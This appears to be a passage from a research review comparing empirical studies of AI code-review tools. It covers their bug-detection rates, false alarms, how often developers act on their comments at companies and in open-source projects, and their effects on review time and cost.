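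The researchers also tested PRGuard, a reviewer they had built. Its DeepSeek version identified 22 of the 31 flaws, but the researchers had included 12 of the cases because PRGuard had discovered them. On the other 19, PRGuard and CodeRabbit identified 12 each. Six of CodeRabbit's eight wrong diagnoses also came from the 12 PRGuard cases, so wrong diagnoses may be less common on a more neutral sample.

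Airbnb tested AI reviewers on flaws from its own private code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used confirmed reports from outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers, and traced 40 flaws to the pull requests that introduced them. GPT-5.5 found 52.5 percent of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 17.5 percent. A revised prompt raised GPT-5.5's score to 57.5 percent, which is only two more of the 40 flaws.

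Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a configuration file. CRBugBench found that large changes are harder to review, but an agent may also miss bugs in a small change if it treats the change as harmless.

In other cases, the agent found the problem but didn't identify it as dangerous. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 examined the same code, in which a service skipped a permission check. Sonnet called this an unconventional way to write the code, while GPT-5.5 concluded that it let anyone perform a privileged operation on another user's behalf.

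AI reviewers probably miss some bugs because of their instructions. In its review prompt, Airbnb tells the agent that it's better to miss a theoretical problem than to report noise. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used a different prompt to have the models audit existing code for 49 known flaws. Sonnet 4.6 found 71.4 percent of them and Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent. The audit also gave the models a list of files to start from, which made the task easier.

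### False alarms

CRBugBench, SecPRBench and the Airbnb study don't measure precision. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden bug also produced many spurious findings.

Two security tools in the SecPRBench study illustrate this trade-off. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because more of its reviews reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it also produced more findings and cost about ten times as much. It found six flaws that every model had missed without such a tool, and the report for each one listed more than a dozen findings.

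A cleaner test for false alarms is to give the reviewer code with the flaw already fixed. Chen and colleagues did this with 50 pull requests. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of them, depending on the model it used. CodeRabbit blocked none, but it reviewed only six. These figures cover only objections serious enough to block a merge, so they don't show how many minor comments were wrong.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to CR-Bench, tries to judge every comment a reviewer makes. It uses 174 known bugs from the SWE-bench problems and measures both how many the reviewer finds and what share of its comments are useful. The best systems found only about a third of the bugs. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, which saw the diff but couldn't open other files or run code. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not act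 as gates, but their results don't show whether this holds for newer agents that can explore the repository.

In the benchmark, Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent of the known bugs, yet 78 percent of its comments counted as useful. A developer could be satisfied with most of those comments and not realize how many bugs the tool missed, so a team should measure usefulness and detection separately.

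"Useful" is also a looser standard than "correct". It includes suggestions about style, and the judging models had instructions to reject a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The three models still disagreed widely. One rated 97.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while another rated only 41.7 percent of them useful. People also disagreed when three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into known bugs, other valid suggestions and noise, with each pair agreeing on 48 to 75 percent of the comments.

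## How many AI review comments developers act on

Published estimates of how often developers act on AI review comments range from about 7 to 74 percent, largely because the studies count different things. One study counts a comment as acted on if a reviewer chooses to post it, another if somebody edits the flagged lines, and a third if a developer clicks a button that closes the discussion. Few studies apply the same measure to human comments. Those that do mostly find that developers act on human comments more often, by a small margin at the software company Atlassian and a very large one in open-source projects.

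### ByteDance's two-stage reviewer

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer used by more than 12,000 people a week at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It has two main stages, each with its own fine-tuned version of a 2024 ByteDance model. The first model, RuleChecker, drafts comments by checking the changed code against 219 rules, which cover problems from misspelled names to infinite loops. The second, ReviewFilter, accepts or rejects each draft. The system then removes near-duplicates.

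The team chose this design to put precision ahead of recall, because developers who received many comments tended to ignore all of them and lost trust in the tool when comments were wrong. In a test on 1,397 code samples, the filter raised precision from 57.0 to 65.6 percent but lowered recall from 45.5 to 39.8 percent. In live use, staff checked a sample of comments every day. By their count, precision was about 25 percent in the first three weeks, before the two-stage design, and peaked at 75.0 percent during the 18 weeks the paper covers.

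Developers may not want a comment even if it is correct, so the team also tracked the Outdated Rate. Each week, it calculates the share of comments seen by developers for which someone later changed at least one flagged line. This is easy to measure, but it can overcount or undercount the comments that developers act on. Suppose an AI reviewer flags a misspelled variable in the online shop's fee function, and the author rewrites that line only to correct "more than 50". The comment counts as a success even if the spelling mistake is still there. If the reviewer flags the fee line because of the refund bug and the author fixes the refund file instead, the comment counts as a failure.

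For code in Go, one of ByteDance's main programming languages, the Outdated Rate stayed at around 15 percent for ten weeks while precision improved. The rate reached 26.7 percent in week 18, after the team began removing rules that performed poorly, including rules that produced correct comments developers ignored. For example, one comment flagged a bare number 100 in the code, which Go's coding standards discourage, but the developer gave the comment a thumbs-down. The rate for ByteDance's human reviewers ranged from 35 to 46 percent.

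Users seemed to find unnecessary comments at least as annoying as wrong ones. In a survey of 137 users, 74.5 percent said the reviews were valuable, 12.4 percent complained about correct but unnecessary comments, and 10.9 percent about incorrect ones.

Removing rules that developers ignore could remove warnings that matter, though it makes sense for bare numbers. Across all languages, developers changed the flagged code after 31.5 percent of comments about spelling but only 18.9 percent of those about algorithms or business logic. The rate for SQL injection, a serious security flaw, was 11.5 percent, though this probably comes from only a few dozen comments. A team that kept the rules with the highest Outdated Rates would keep the spelling rule and might drop the other two.

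### Atlassian's filter for comments developers will act on

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, built this preference into its reviewer. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of use in more than 1,900 of the company's own repositories. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, drafts the comments, and a smaller OpenAI model rejects those that don't match the code. A third model, a filter that Atlassian calls a "comment ranker", then predicts whether developers will act on each remaining comment. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether the code had changed afterwards.

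Of more than 54,000 AI review comments, 38.7 percent led to code changes in later commits, compared with 44.45 percent of human comments. This is the smallest gap among the company studies that compare all of an AI reviewer's posted comments with human ones.

The filter contributes to that result, but it can also discard useful comments. Suppose a model drafts 100 comments and developers would act on 20 of them. A filter that keeps 40 drafts, including 16 of those 20, doubles the adoption rate from 20 to 40 percent. Developers see far fewer comments they would ignore, but they also lose four they would have used. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues measure adoption only for the comments that passed the filter, so their figure doesn't show how many useful ones were discarded.

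### Mozilla and Ubisoft: the reviewer decides

At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the video-game company Ubisoft, people did the filtering. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, gave 59 reviewers a tool called RevMate, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. RevMate suggested comments to the *reviewer*, who could post them, edit them first or reject them. The trial lasted five to six weeks and covered 587 patch reviews, 165 at Mozilla and 422 at Ubisoft. (A patch is roughly the same as a pull request.)

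Reviewers accepted 8.1 percent of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2 percent at Ubisoft. The Ubisoft figure counts as rejected 410 comments that reviewers opened but never judged. Without them, the acceptance rate would be about 11 percent. Reviewers marked another 14.6 percent at Mozilla and 20.5 percent at Ubisoft as useful tips that they didn't want to post. Some of these tips would have been more useful to the patch's author before it went out for review.

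About four fifths of the comments concerned how the code worked, such as faulty logic or missing checks on input. Reviewers at each company accepted only about 5 percent of these functional comments, compared with 18 to 19 percent of comments that suggested refactoring. Reviewers can easily judge a suggestion to rename or reorganize something from the code on the screen, while a supposed logic error may take investigation and turn out to be false. Reviewers at Mozilla, who had to judge every comment, dismissed 35 percent as trivial and 33 percent as incorrect.

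At Ubisoft, patch authors later revised the code around 73.9 percent of 69 AI comments that reviewers had accepted, about the same as the 73.2 percent for 1,211 human comments on other patches. However, reviewers had to post the AI comments under their own names, so patch authors may have thought that a colleague had written them. The 73.9 percent also excludes comments that reviewers rejected. If that rate holds for all accepted comments, only about 5 percent of RevMate's suggestions at Ubisoft were followed by a revision.

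The telecoms company Ericsson tried a simpler tool with even older models, Llama 2 and Code Llama. For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers to use the tool in their daily work for fifteen days, but didn't measure how many of its comments they acted on. Two developers used it regularly, five used it sometimes and two tried it once. Four said it saved them time. Asked about unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it got facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues call the results encouraging, but nine people's opinions of obsolete models are weak evidence about current tools.

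### A 2026 deployment at GA technologies

The most recent company data come from GA technologies, a Japanese property-technology company. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) examines Kleene, a reviewer that developers run on their own machines before opening a pull request. Developers ran it 942 times between July and September 2026. It drafted 13,287 comments and withheld 42 percent of them. Before reporting a problem, its agents must check whether the problem could cause a failure or future maintenance work, whether it affects other people who write similar code, and whether the reasons given would persuade the developer.

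Asada and colleagues traced one group of comments in detail, those that cited rules the system had extracted from past human reviews. Kleene drafted 1,799 of these, showed 885 and recorded a fix for 190, which is 21 percent of the comments shown and 11 percent of the drafts. In 51 of the 190 cases, nobody had decided to accept the comment, because Kleene was running in a mode that makes repairs automatically. One edit can also be recorded as the fix for several comments, and 58 of the 190 were on the same line as another comment with a recorded fix.

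Asada and colleagues point out that these figures are not comparable with those from pull-request tools. An author tidying up unfinished work in private has less to lose by accepting a suggestion than one whose change is already under review. Kleene also sometimes cited a rule without requesting a change. In one comment, it cited a rule against duplicated code but asked for nothing because the author had already noted the duplication and linked to a plan for dealing with it. Such a comment gives the developer nothing to act on, but a study could still count it as not adopted.

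### Suggestions in open-source projects

The largest comparison of AI and human reviewers, by Zhong and colleagues, covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 public GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. They measured adoption only for comments that included replacement code. AI reviewers supplied such code in 57 percent of the conversations they started, and human reviewers did so in 21 percent of theirs.

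In one study, developers adopted 16.6 percent of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5 percent of 25,673 human ones. A suggestion counted as adopted only if someone edited the exact line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code, the edit survived later commits, and the pull request was merged.

AI and human reviewers commented on different things. More than 95 percent of AI comments proposed improvements to the code or reported defects. About half of human comments also proposed improvements, but people asked many more questions. When people reviewed code by other people, they were trying to understand it in 31 percent of their comments, for example by asking why the author had removed something. Another 4 to 6 percent shared knowledge about the project. Human comments were also much easier to read, according to a standard readability formula.

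This difference in subject doesn't explain the gap in adoption. Developers adopted 53.7 percent of human suggestions about defects and 16.7 percent of AI suggestions about defects. For code improvements, the figures were 59.2 and 16.8 percent. But AI reviewers attach replacement code most of the time, whereas people may attach it only when the fix is simple and they are sure of it, which would raise the human adoption rate.

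The strict definition also leaves out some comments that were useful even though the developer didn't use the suggested code. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The most common reason for rejection was that the suggestion was wrong (28.7 percent), but in 24.0 percent of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way. The sample may not be typical, because at least 85 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply.

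A looser measure in the same study counts any related change that reached the merged code, whether or not it followed the suggestion. When a person wrote the code, 24.5 percent of AI comments and 47.6 percent of human comments led to such a change without further discussion. Developers acted on human comments about twice as often as on AI comments by this measure, compared with more than three times as often by the stricter one.

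Adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and slightly more complex. On average, every 100 of them added about 24 lines, compared with about 9 for every 100 human suggestions. Zhong and colleagues measured complexity by counting the separate paths a program can take through the code. Human suggestions slightly reduced that number.

These changes are small, and some of the extra code may be necessary. Fixing a missing check usually adds a condition and a few lines, while renaming a variable adds none. AI reviewers made far more suggestions about defects, and the comparison of size and complexity doesn't adjust for that. The result also varied by product. Adopted suggestions from one tool, Greptile, made code simpler on average.

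### Closed discussions and polite replies

Other studies of open-source projects report much higher figures for similar tools. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analyzed 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved when a project member marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub. By that measure, developers resolved 72.9 percent of comments from Copilot, 67.2 percent from Cursor and 54.8 percent from OpenAI's Codex.

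A developer can close a comment thread without changing the code, perhaps because the comment was wrong. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that closing a thread, applying a suggested edit and fixing the problem are separate outcomes. It also cites the appliance maker Beko, which reported that 73.8 percent of automated comments were resolved.

Unresolved threads are also unreliable evidence of whether developers acted on a comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread. In 112, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. But developers had replied to only 7 percent of all unresolved comments, so the reasons for ignoring most of them are unknown.

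In this study, comments with ready-made code were the most likely to count as useful, and long comments were less likely to be useful. In the survey of Microsoft developers by Newman and colleagues, 53 percent reported AI comments that were too wordy or complex, and 39 percent said there were too many. About a third said AI feedback was sometimes wrong because the tool lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers who edited a RevMate comment before posting it usually shortened it.

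A study's acceptance rate can depend as much on which comments it counts as on how it defines success. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 projects. Only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of those, rejected 56.3 percent and discussed the rest. Explicit acceptances were therefore 3.4 percent of all comments. The true adoption rate could be much higher, because a developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying.

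### Pull requests that only an AI reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied whether pull requests were merged, rather than whether developers acted on individual comments. They started with 3,109 pull requests by coding agents and compared reviewers on the 2,456 that had comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes.

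| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people, but the comparison doesn't show that AI review caused the lower merge rate. AI reviewers comment automatically, even on pull requests that no maintainer opens, while people are more likely to comment on changes they want. A pull request that people ignore will therefore have only AI comments, and it will probably never merge, with or without the AI reviewer. The study also doesn't adjust for the project, the size of the change or the agent that wrote it.

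A lower merge rate isn't necessarily a bad result, because review is supposed to stop bad changes. An AI reviewer that correctly exposed a broken pull request would lower its own merge rate.

Some of the gap in merge rates comes from pull requests that were still open. Among those that had closed, 56.4 percent merged after AI-only review and 76.0 percent after human-only review. A similar difference could affect the study by Zhong and colleagues, which counts a suggestion as adopted only if the pull request merges. If merge rates there differed by the same proportion, the human adoption rate of 56.5 percent would fall to about 42 percent on pull requests like those reviewed only by AI. That is still far above the AI adoption rate of 16.6 percent, so merge rates probably explain only part of the gap in adoption.

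Chowdhury and colleagues attribute many of the failed pull requests to noisy comments. They searched the comments on the 98 closed, AI-only pull requests for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. They defined each pull request's "signal ratio" as the share of its comments that contained these keywords. The ratio was 30 percent or less in 60.2 percent of these pull requests.

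A keyword count is a weak measure of noise. The search may miss a comment that describes a real bug, such as that customers with an order of exactly 50 euros still pay for delivery, and it can match a false warning about a crash. Chowdhury and colleagues checked the matching comments by hand, which would remove some false matches but wouldn't recover useful comments the search missed. Many pull requests also had only a few comments, so a single match could move a pull request from the lowest category to the highest.

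The larger problem is that the study measured only pull requests that failed. If comments on merged pull requests had equally low ratios, noise couldn't explain why some merged and others didn't. GitHub's security scanner commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests, more than any other tool, so the sample is less representative of general-purpose AI reviewers than the paper's title suggests.

### Which figures are comparable

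The safest comparison is between AI and human comments in the same study, because both face the same definition and similar developers.

| Setting | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Go code | Someone later edits a flagged line | 26.7% | 35–46% | Human figure; roughly, Atlassian |
| Atlassian | Code changes in a later commit | 38.7% | 44.5% | Human figure; roughly, ByteDance |
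| Mozilla and Ubisoft | A reviewer posts the suggested comment | 8.1% and 7.2% | Not measured | Each other |
| Ubisoft, posted comments only | The author revises the surrounding code | 73.9% | 73.2% | Human figure |
| 300 open-source projects, suggestions | The suggested code reaches the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% | Human figure |
| Same projects, comments on human-written code | A related change follows without discussion | 24.5% | 47.6% | Human figure |
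| 341 Python projects | A project member closes the thread | 54.8–72.9% | Not measured | The three tools with each other |
| CodeRabbit, comments with a reply | The reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | Not measured | None of the others |
| GA technologies, rule-based comments | A fix before the pull request opens | 21% | Not measured | None of the others |

Developers at ByteDance acted on AI comments 58 to 76 percent as often as on human ones, depending on which end of the human range is used. At Atlassian the figure was 87 percent. In the open-source projects, it was 29 percent for suggested code and 51 percent by the looser measure. The gap between AI and human reviewers was therefore smaller at the two companies, but that doesn't prove that company developers are more receptive to AI comments. Both companies had filtered out comments that their developers were likely to ignore, and ByteDance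 had adapted its rules to its own coding standards, whereas a volunteer project may use a standard product unchanged. Contributors to volunteer projects can also abandon a pull request more easily than employees can.

Cynthia and colleagues cite a Google study in which developers used AI-suggested edits to address 7.5 percent of all review comments. That figure is not comparable to RevMate's 7.2 percent, because the AI in the Google study wrote fixes for comments that reviewers had already made.

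The age of the models is another obstacle. The results from ByteDance, Atlassian, Mozilla, Ubisoft and Ericsson all come from models released before 2025, so they are mainly of historical interest. The data from Zhong and colleagues stop in November 2025, and their public records don't show which version of a tool wrote each comment. Lin and colleagues found that developers' acceptance of CodeRabbit's comments rose between its release in 2023 and September 2025, which suggests newer versions do better.

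Models have also become much better at finding known bugs, but this doesn't necessarily mean developers act on a larger share of their comments. The 2026 data from GA technologies don't include figures for human reviewers, so they can't show whether developers act on current models' comments as often as on human ones.

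## Whether AI review saves time

Acting on an AI reviewer's comments takes time, because developers have to read them, check them and fix the code. Whether the reviewer saves more time than it uses depends on what a study measures. *Reviewing time* is the minutes a person spends reading a change and commenting on it. *Closing time* runs from the opening of a pull request until someone merges or rejects it. *Output* is the software that reaches users.

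The time a colleague spends reviewing a pull request and the time it stays open can change independently. Suppose an online shop's pull request to change its delivery fee stays open for six hours, and a colleague spends 15 minutes of that reading it. An AI reviewer that explains the diff might cut the reading time to 10 minutes but would hardly affect the six hours. If it comments immediately and the author fixes the mistakes before the colleague is free, the pull request might close an hour earlier, though the colleague still reads for 15 minutes. Neither saving gets the new fee to customers sooner if the shop is waiting for its finance team to approve it.

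Most of the time a pull request takes to close is probably spent waiting. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) cites older studies in which approval took a median of under 4 hours at Google, 17.5 hours at AMD and 18.9 hours for Microsoft Office. Google's developers spent only 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Reading code faster would therefore do little on its own to close pull requests sooner.

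### Slower pull requests at Beko

Cihan and colleagues studied the home-appliance maker Beko, where 238 practitioners on ten projects had access to an AI reviewer. Beko had adapted it from Qodo's open-source tool PR-Agent. The adapted tool commented on each pull request automatically, and people could still add their own reviews. The first project adopted it in November 2023, and data collection ended in September 2024. Three projects had used it long enough to analyze, with a total of 4,335 pull requests, of which 1,568 came after the tool's introduction.

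From May 2024, developers had to label every comment before they could merge their code. They marked 73.8 percent of 1,408 AI comments as "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3 percent as "won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or impossible to implement. The resolved share ranged from 55 percent in one project to 90 percent in another.

Some developers may have marked comments "resolved" just to get rid of them. The researchers counted 88 commits (saved sets of edits) between the AI's comments and the first human comment and another 69 after that, a total of 157 for about 1,040 resolved comments. One commit can deal with several comments, and the count may leave out pull requests that no person commented on, but the small number of commits is a reason to treat 73.8 percent as an upper estimate.

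Average closing time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

| Project | Closing time before | Closing time after | Change | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | +65% | 0.14 and 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | −49% | 0.37 and 0.08 |
| AI platform | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | +51% | 0.50 and 0.49 |
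| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | +42% | 0.31 and 0.28 |

All the changes in closing time are statistically significant, but the overall average depends heavily on one project, the AI platform. The published averages imply that this project accounted for less than a fifth of the later pull requests but more than half of their total closing time.

The simplest explanation for the delay is that authors had more to do. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, so authors who had received about one comment on every three pull requests now received almost four on each. Presumably some of the extra time went into real improvements, but not all of it did, since one developer complained that each fix triggered a new review whose comments were often redundant.

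The labelling rule could also have delayed merges, because it blocked each one until the author had dealt with every comment. Summer holidays may have contributed too, since Beko's staff told the researchers that work slows down in summer, and most of the AI platform's months with the tool fell between late spring and September. Cihan and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects without the tool, so they couldn't separate its effect from these other factors.

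On the e-commerce portal, human comments doubled and closing time rose. On the management platform, human comments fell by more than three quarters and closing time halved. The published figures there could reflect the AI reviewer taking over part of the work or people reviewing less carefully.

Developers' opinions were mildly positive. Of the 22 who answered a general survey, ten thought development had become faster, eight of them only slightly. Four saw no effect and three reported a minor slowdown. Fourteen saw a minor improvement in code quality. Nine saw no effect on knowledge sharing, and eight saw a positive one.

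Pull request authors also rated the AI comments on 38 pull requests, with an average of 3.46 out of 5. Ratings were lowest (2.72) on the management platform, the only project that got faster, and highest (4.04) on the e-commerce portal. With so few ratings this may be chance, but it is a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of time saved.

These results are dated because they come from a 2023 OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4 Turbo in one place and GPT-4-32K in others. A current model should make fewer mistaken comments. It should also find more real bugs, which take time to fix, so closing times wouldn't necessarily fall.

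### Reviewers who feel faster and still can't keep up

The 2026 Microsoft study has much more recent data, but it covers developers' perceptions rather than measured times. Newman and colleagues chose most of their 24 interviewees because they had commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories. They emailed the survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a pull request and used 2,590 responses (9 percent). Of those respondents, 1,806 reached the end. Developers who struggle with review may have been keener to answer, or too busy to.

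Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI to review code, and four fifths of those did so at least half the time. Ninety-three percent had seen a bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. These figures are probably higher than at most employers, because the company gives its developers wide access to AI and encourages them to experiment. The most common use was to understand a pull request, at 79 percent. Only 23 percent had AI post its comments unedited.

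Sixty-eight percent of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, while 11 percent said it had made it slower. Seventy-eight percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But 3.4 times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that it was hard to keep up with the volume and pace of review. Fifty-six percent said this had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 percent said it had become easier.

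Newman and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, had less trouble keeping up. None of the four measures of use and exposure was linked to less difficulty. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with an effect size of 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A survey could find that AI users have more trouble keeping up with code reviews even if AI saves them time, because developers with more reviews may be more likely to use it. Suppose one developer receives 10 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each, or 5 hours in total. Another receives 30, which would take 15 hours, and uses AI to cut the time to 20 minutes each. AI saves the second developer 5 hours a week, but the remaining 10 hours of reviewing are still twice what the first developer spends.

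The interviews support this explanation. One developer wrote a review agent after realizing that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". The researchers also asked whether keeping up had become harder or easier over time, which should cancel out long-standing differences in reviewers' workloads. AI use wasn't associated with an improvement on this question either. But if the busiest reviewers also had the largest increase in pull requests, AI could have helped them while keeping up still became harder.

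To keep the questionnaire short, Newman and colleagues split it in two, and the question about speed went to different respondents from the question about keeping up. The survey therefore can't show whether the people who felt faster were keeping up any better. The results are compatible with the possibility that AI review saves time on each pull request but growth in the number of pull requests has used up the time saved.

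Checking the AI's comments uses up some of the time that AI review saves. Among developers who had seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid. Twenty-eight percent said AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. One interviewee avoided running AI on colleagues' changes because whoever starts the review becomes responsible for verifying everything it reports. Reviews can also get faster because people check less, which worried some respondents.

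AI review also moves some of the work to the author. When authors run an AI review before they submit, reviewers get cleaner code, but authors spend time making the fixes. One developer at Microsoft could produce five pull requests a day but was held back by handling feedback, restarting builds and "babysitting the pull requests".

### More code and a longer queue

Studies of whole companies can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version of the working paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. It measures what happens when firms adopt AI tools for *writing* code, and doesn't compare firms with and without AI review.

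Because firms adopted the tools at different times, the two Harvard economists could compare how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that hadn't yet adopted changed over the same period. If pull requests rose by 30 percent at adopters and 7 percent elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the tool would be about 23 percentage points. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take.

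After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting resolved issues, meaning tasks in the project tracker Jira whose code had gone live. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. The tasks also hadn't become larger, according to a model that predicts how long each one takes.

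The extra code was delayed in review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, says the average time from submission to merge rose 49 percent. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and 14 percent more of the workforce took part in reviewing.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

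| Change after adopting coding agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the August version's maximum, so the claim "more code but no more software" is now too strong. Output seems to have risen about a third as much as the amount of code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

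The revision also reports waiting time and review time separately. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5 percent longer. The second figure is probably still elapsed time, including hours when the reviewer was doing something else. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4 percent. If this refers to total hours, and the number of pull requests rose by 35.7 percent, reviewers spent only about 6 percent more time on each one. Most of the delay would then come from waiting.

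AI review may have contributed to these results, though the study doesn't isolate its effect. According to Slashdot, 80 percent of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments. Suppose a firm had 100 comments before it adopted coding agents and 135 on the same number of pull requests afterwards. If AI wrote 23.3 percent of the 135, or about 31, people wrote the other 104. Nearly all of the increase could therefore be AI comments, and answering them could have slowed pull requests, as it may have at Beko. But the queue might have been even longer without AI review.

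Woodruff, a software writer, had argued that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by approving it without proper review, and withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper. The rise in changes sent back suggests that reviewers at these firms were still reading the code. But firms that pay to track their engineers may be more disciplined than most, and, as Woodruff points out, the paper has no data on production incidents.

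Adding reviewers would not easily shorten the queue, because people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. AI could help more people review by explaining unfamiliar code to them, which is how some of the Microsoft interviewees used it. Automatic approval shortens the wait more directly, and the reductions in review time that Meta reports come from changes that mostly didn't have to wait for a person. If a bot only adds comments, changes still have to wait for human approval.

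Chen and Stratton also project output to 2031. In their model, output rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off if review stays at its current pace, but rises by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff expects managers to respond to such numbers by setting targets for closing time, which a team can meet either by making changes easier to understand or by approving them with less scrutiny. Closing times alone would not show which the team had done.

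Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain in coding disappears before release. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would have to be used in fixed proportions. If A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is:

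Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI effort (A) while human effort (H) stays at 1 raises output by about 21 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent, because human effort would limit output. The equal weights are only an illustration, and an AI reviewer good enough to replace human reviewers would raise the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

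Jellyfish reached a more favorable conclusion in an analysis published with OpenAI. Going from no AI use to use on every coding day corresponded to a fall in median cycle time, the time it takes to get code into production, from 16.7 to 12.7 hours. But this compares companies with different levels of AI use, and the heaviest users may have had faster processes to begin with. Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's data to follow companies before and after adoption, which is better evidence of the tools' effect.

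None of these studies assigned AI review at random. A company could turn it on for randomly chosen teams and record how long each team spends reviewing, how long its pull requests take to close and how much work it finishes. Randomly choosing individual pull requests would be less reliable, because reviewers who save time on some pull requests have more time for the others, so those without AI review would speed up too.

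### What a review costs

The AI reviewer at Beko cost $0.48 per pull request and processed an average of 3,937 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Current agents read far more of the codebase and can cost much more. The table shows how much developer time each review would have to save to pay for itself, assuming a developer's time costs the company $100 an hour.

| AI reviewer | Cost | Developer time worth the same |
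|---|---|---|
| Beko's tool, 2023–24 | $0.48 per pull request | 17 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in CRBugBench | About $0.62 per review | 22 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 in CRBugBench | $2.97 per review | 1.8 minutes |
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–25 per review | 9–15 minutes |

These reviewers examined different code at different depths, so the table doesn't show which is the best value. It also leaves out the benefit of catching a bug before release, which could outweigh any time saved.

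With the cheaper tools, developers' time can easily cost more than the model. Developers at Beko declined to act on 26.2 percent of the labelled comments. With an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, that is about one unused comment per pull request. If a developer takes two minutes to read and dismiss it, that time costs the company over $3, more than six times the price of the review.

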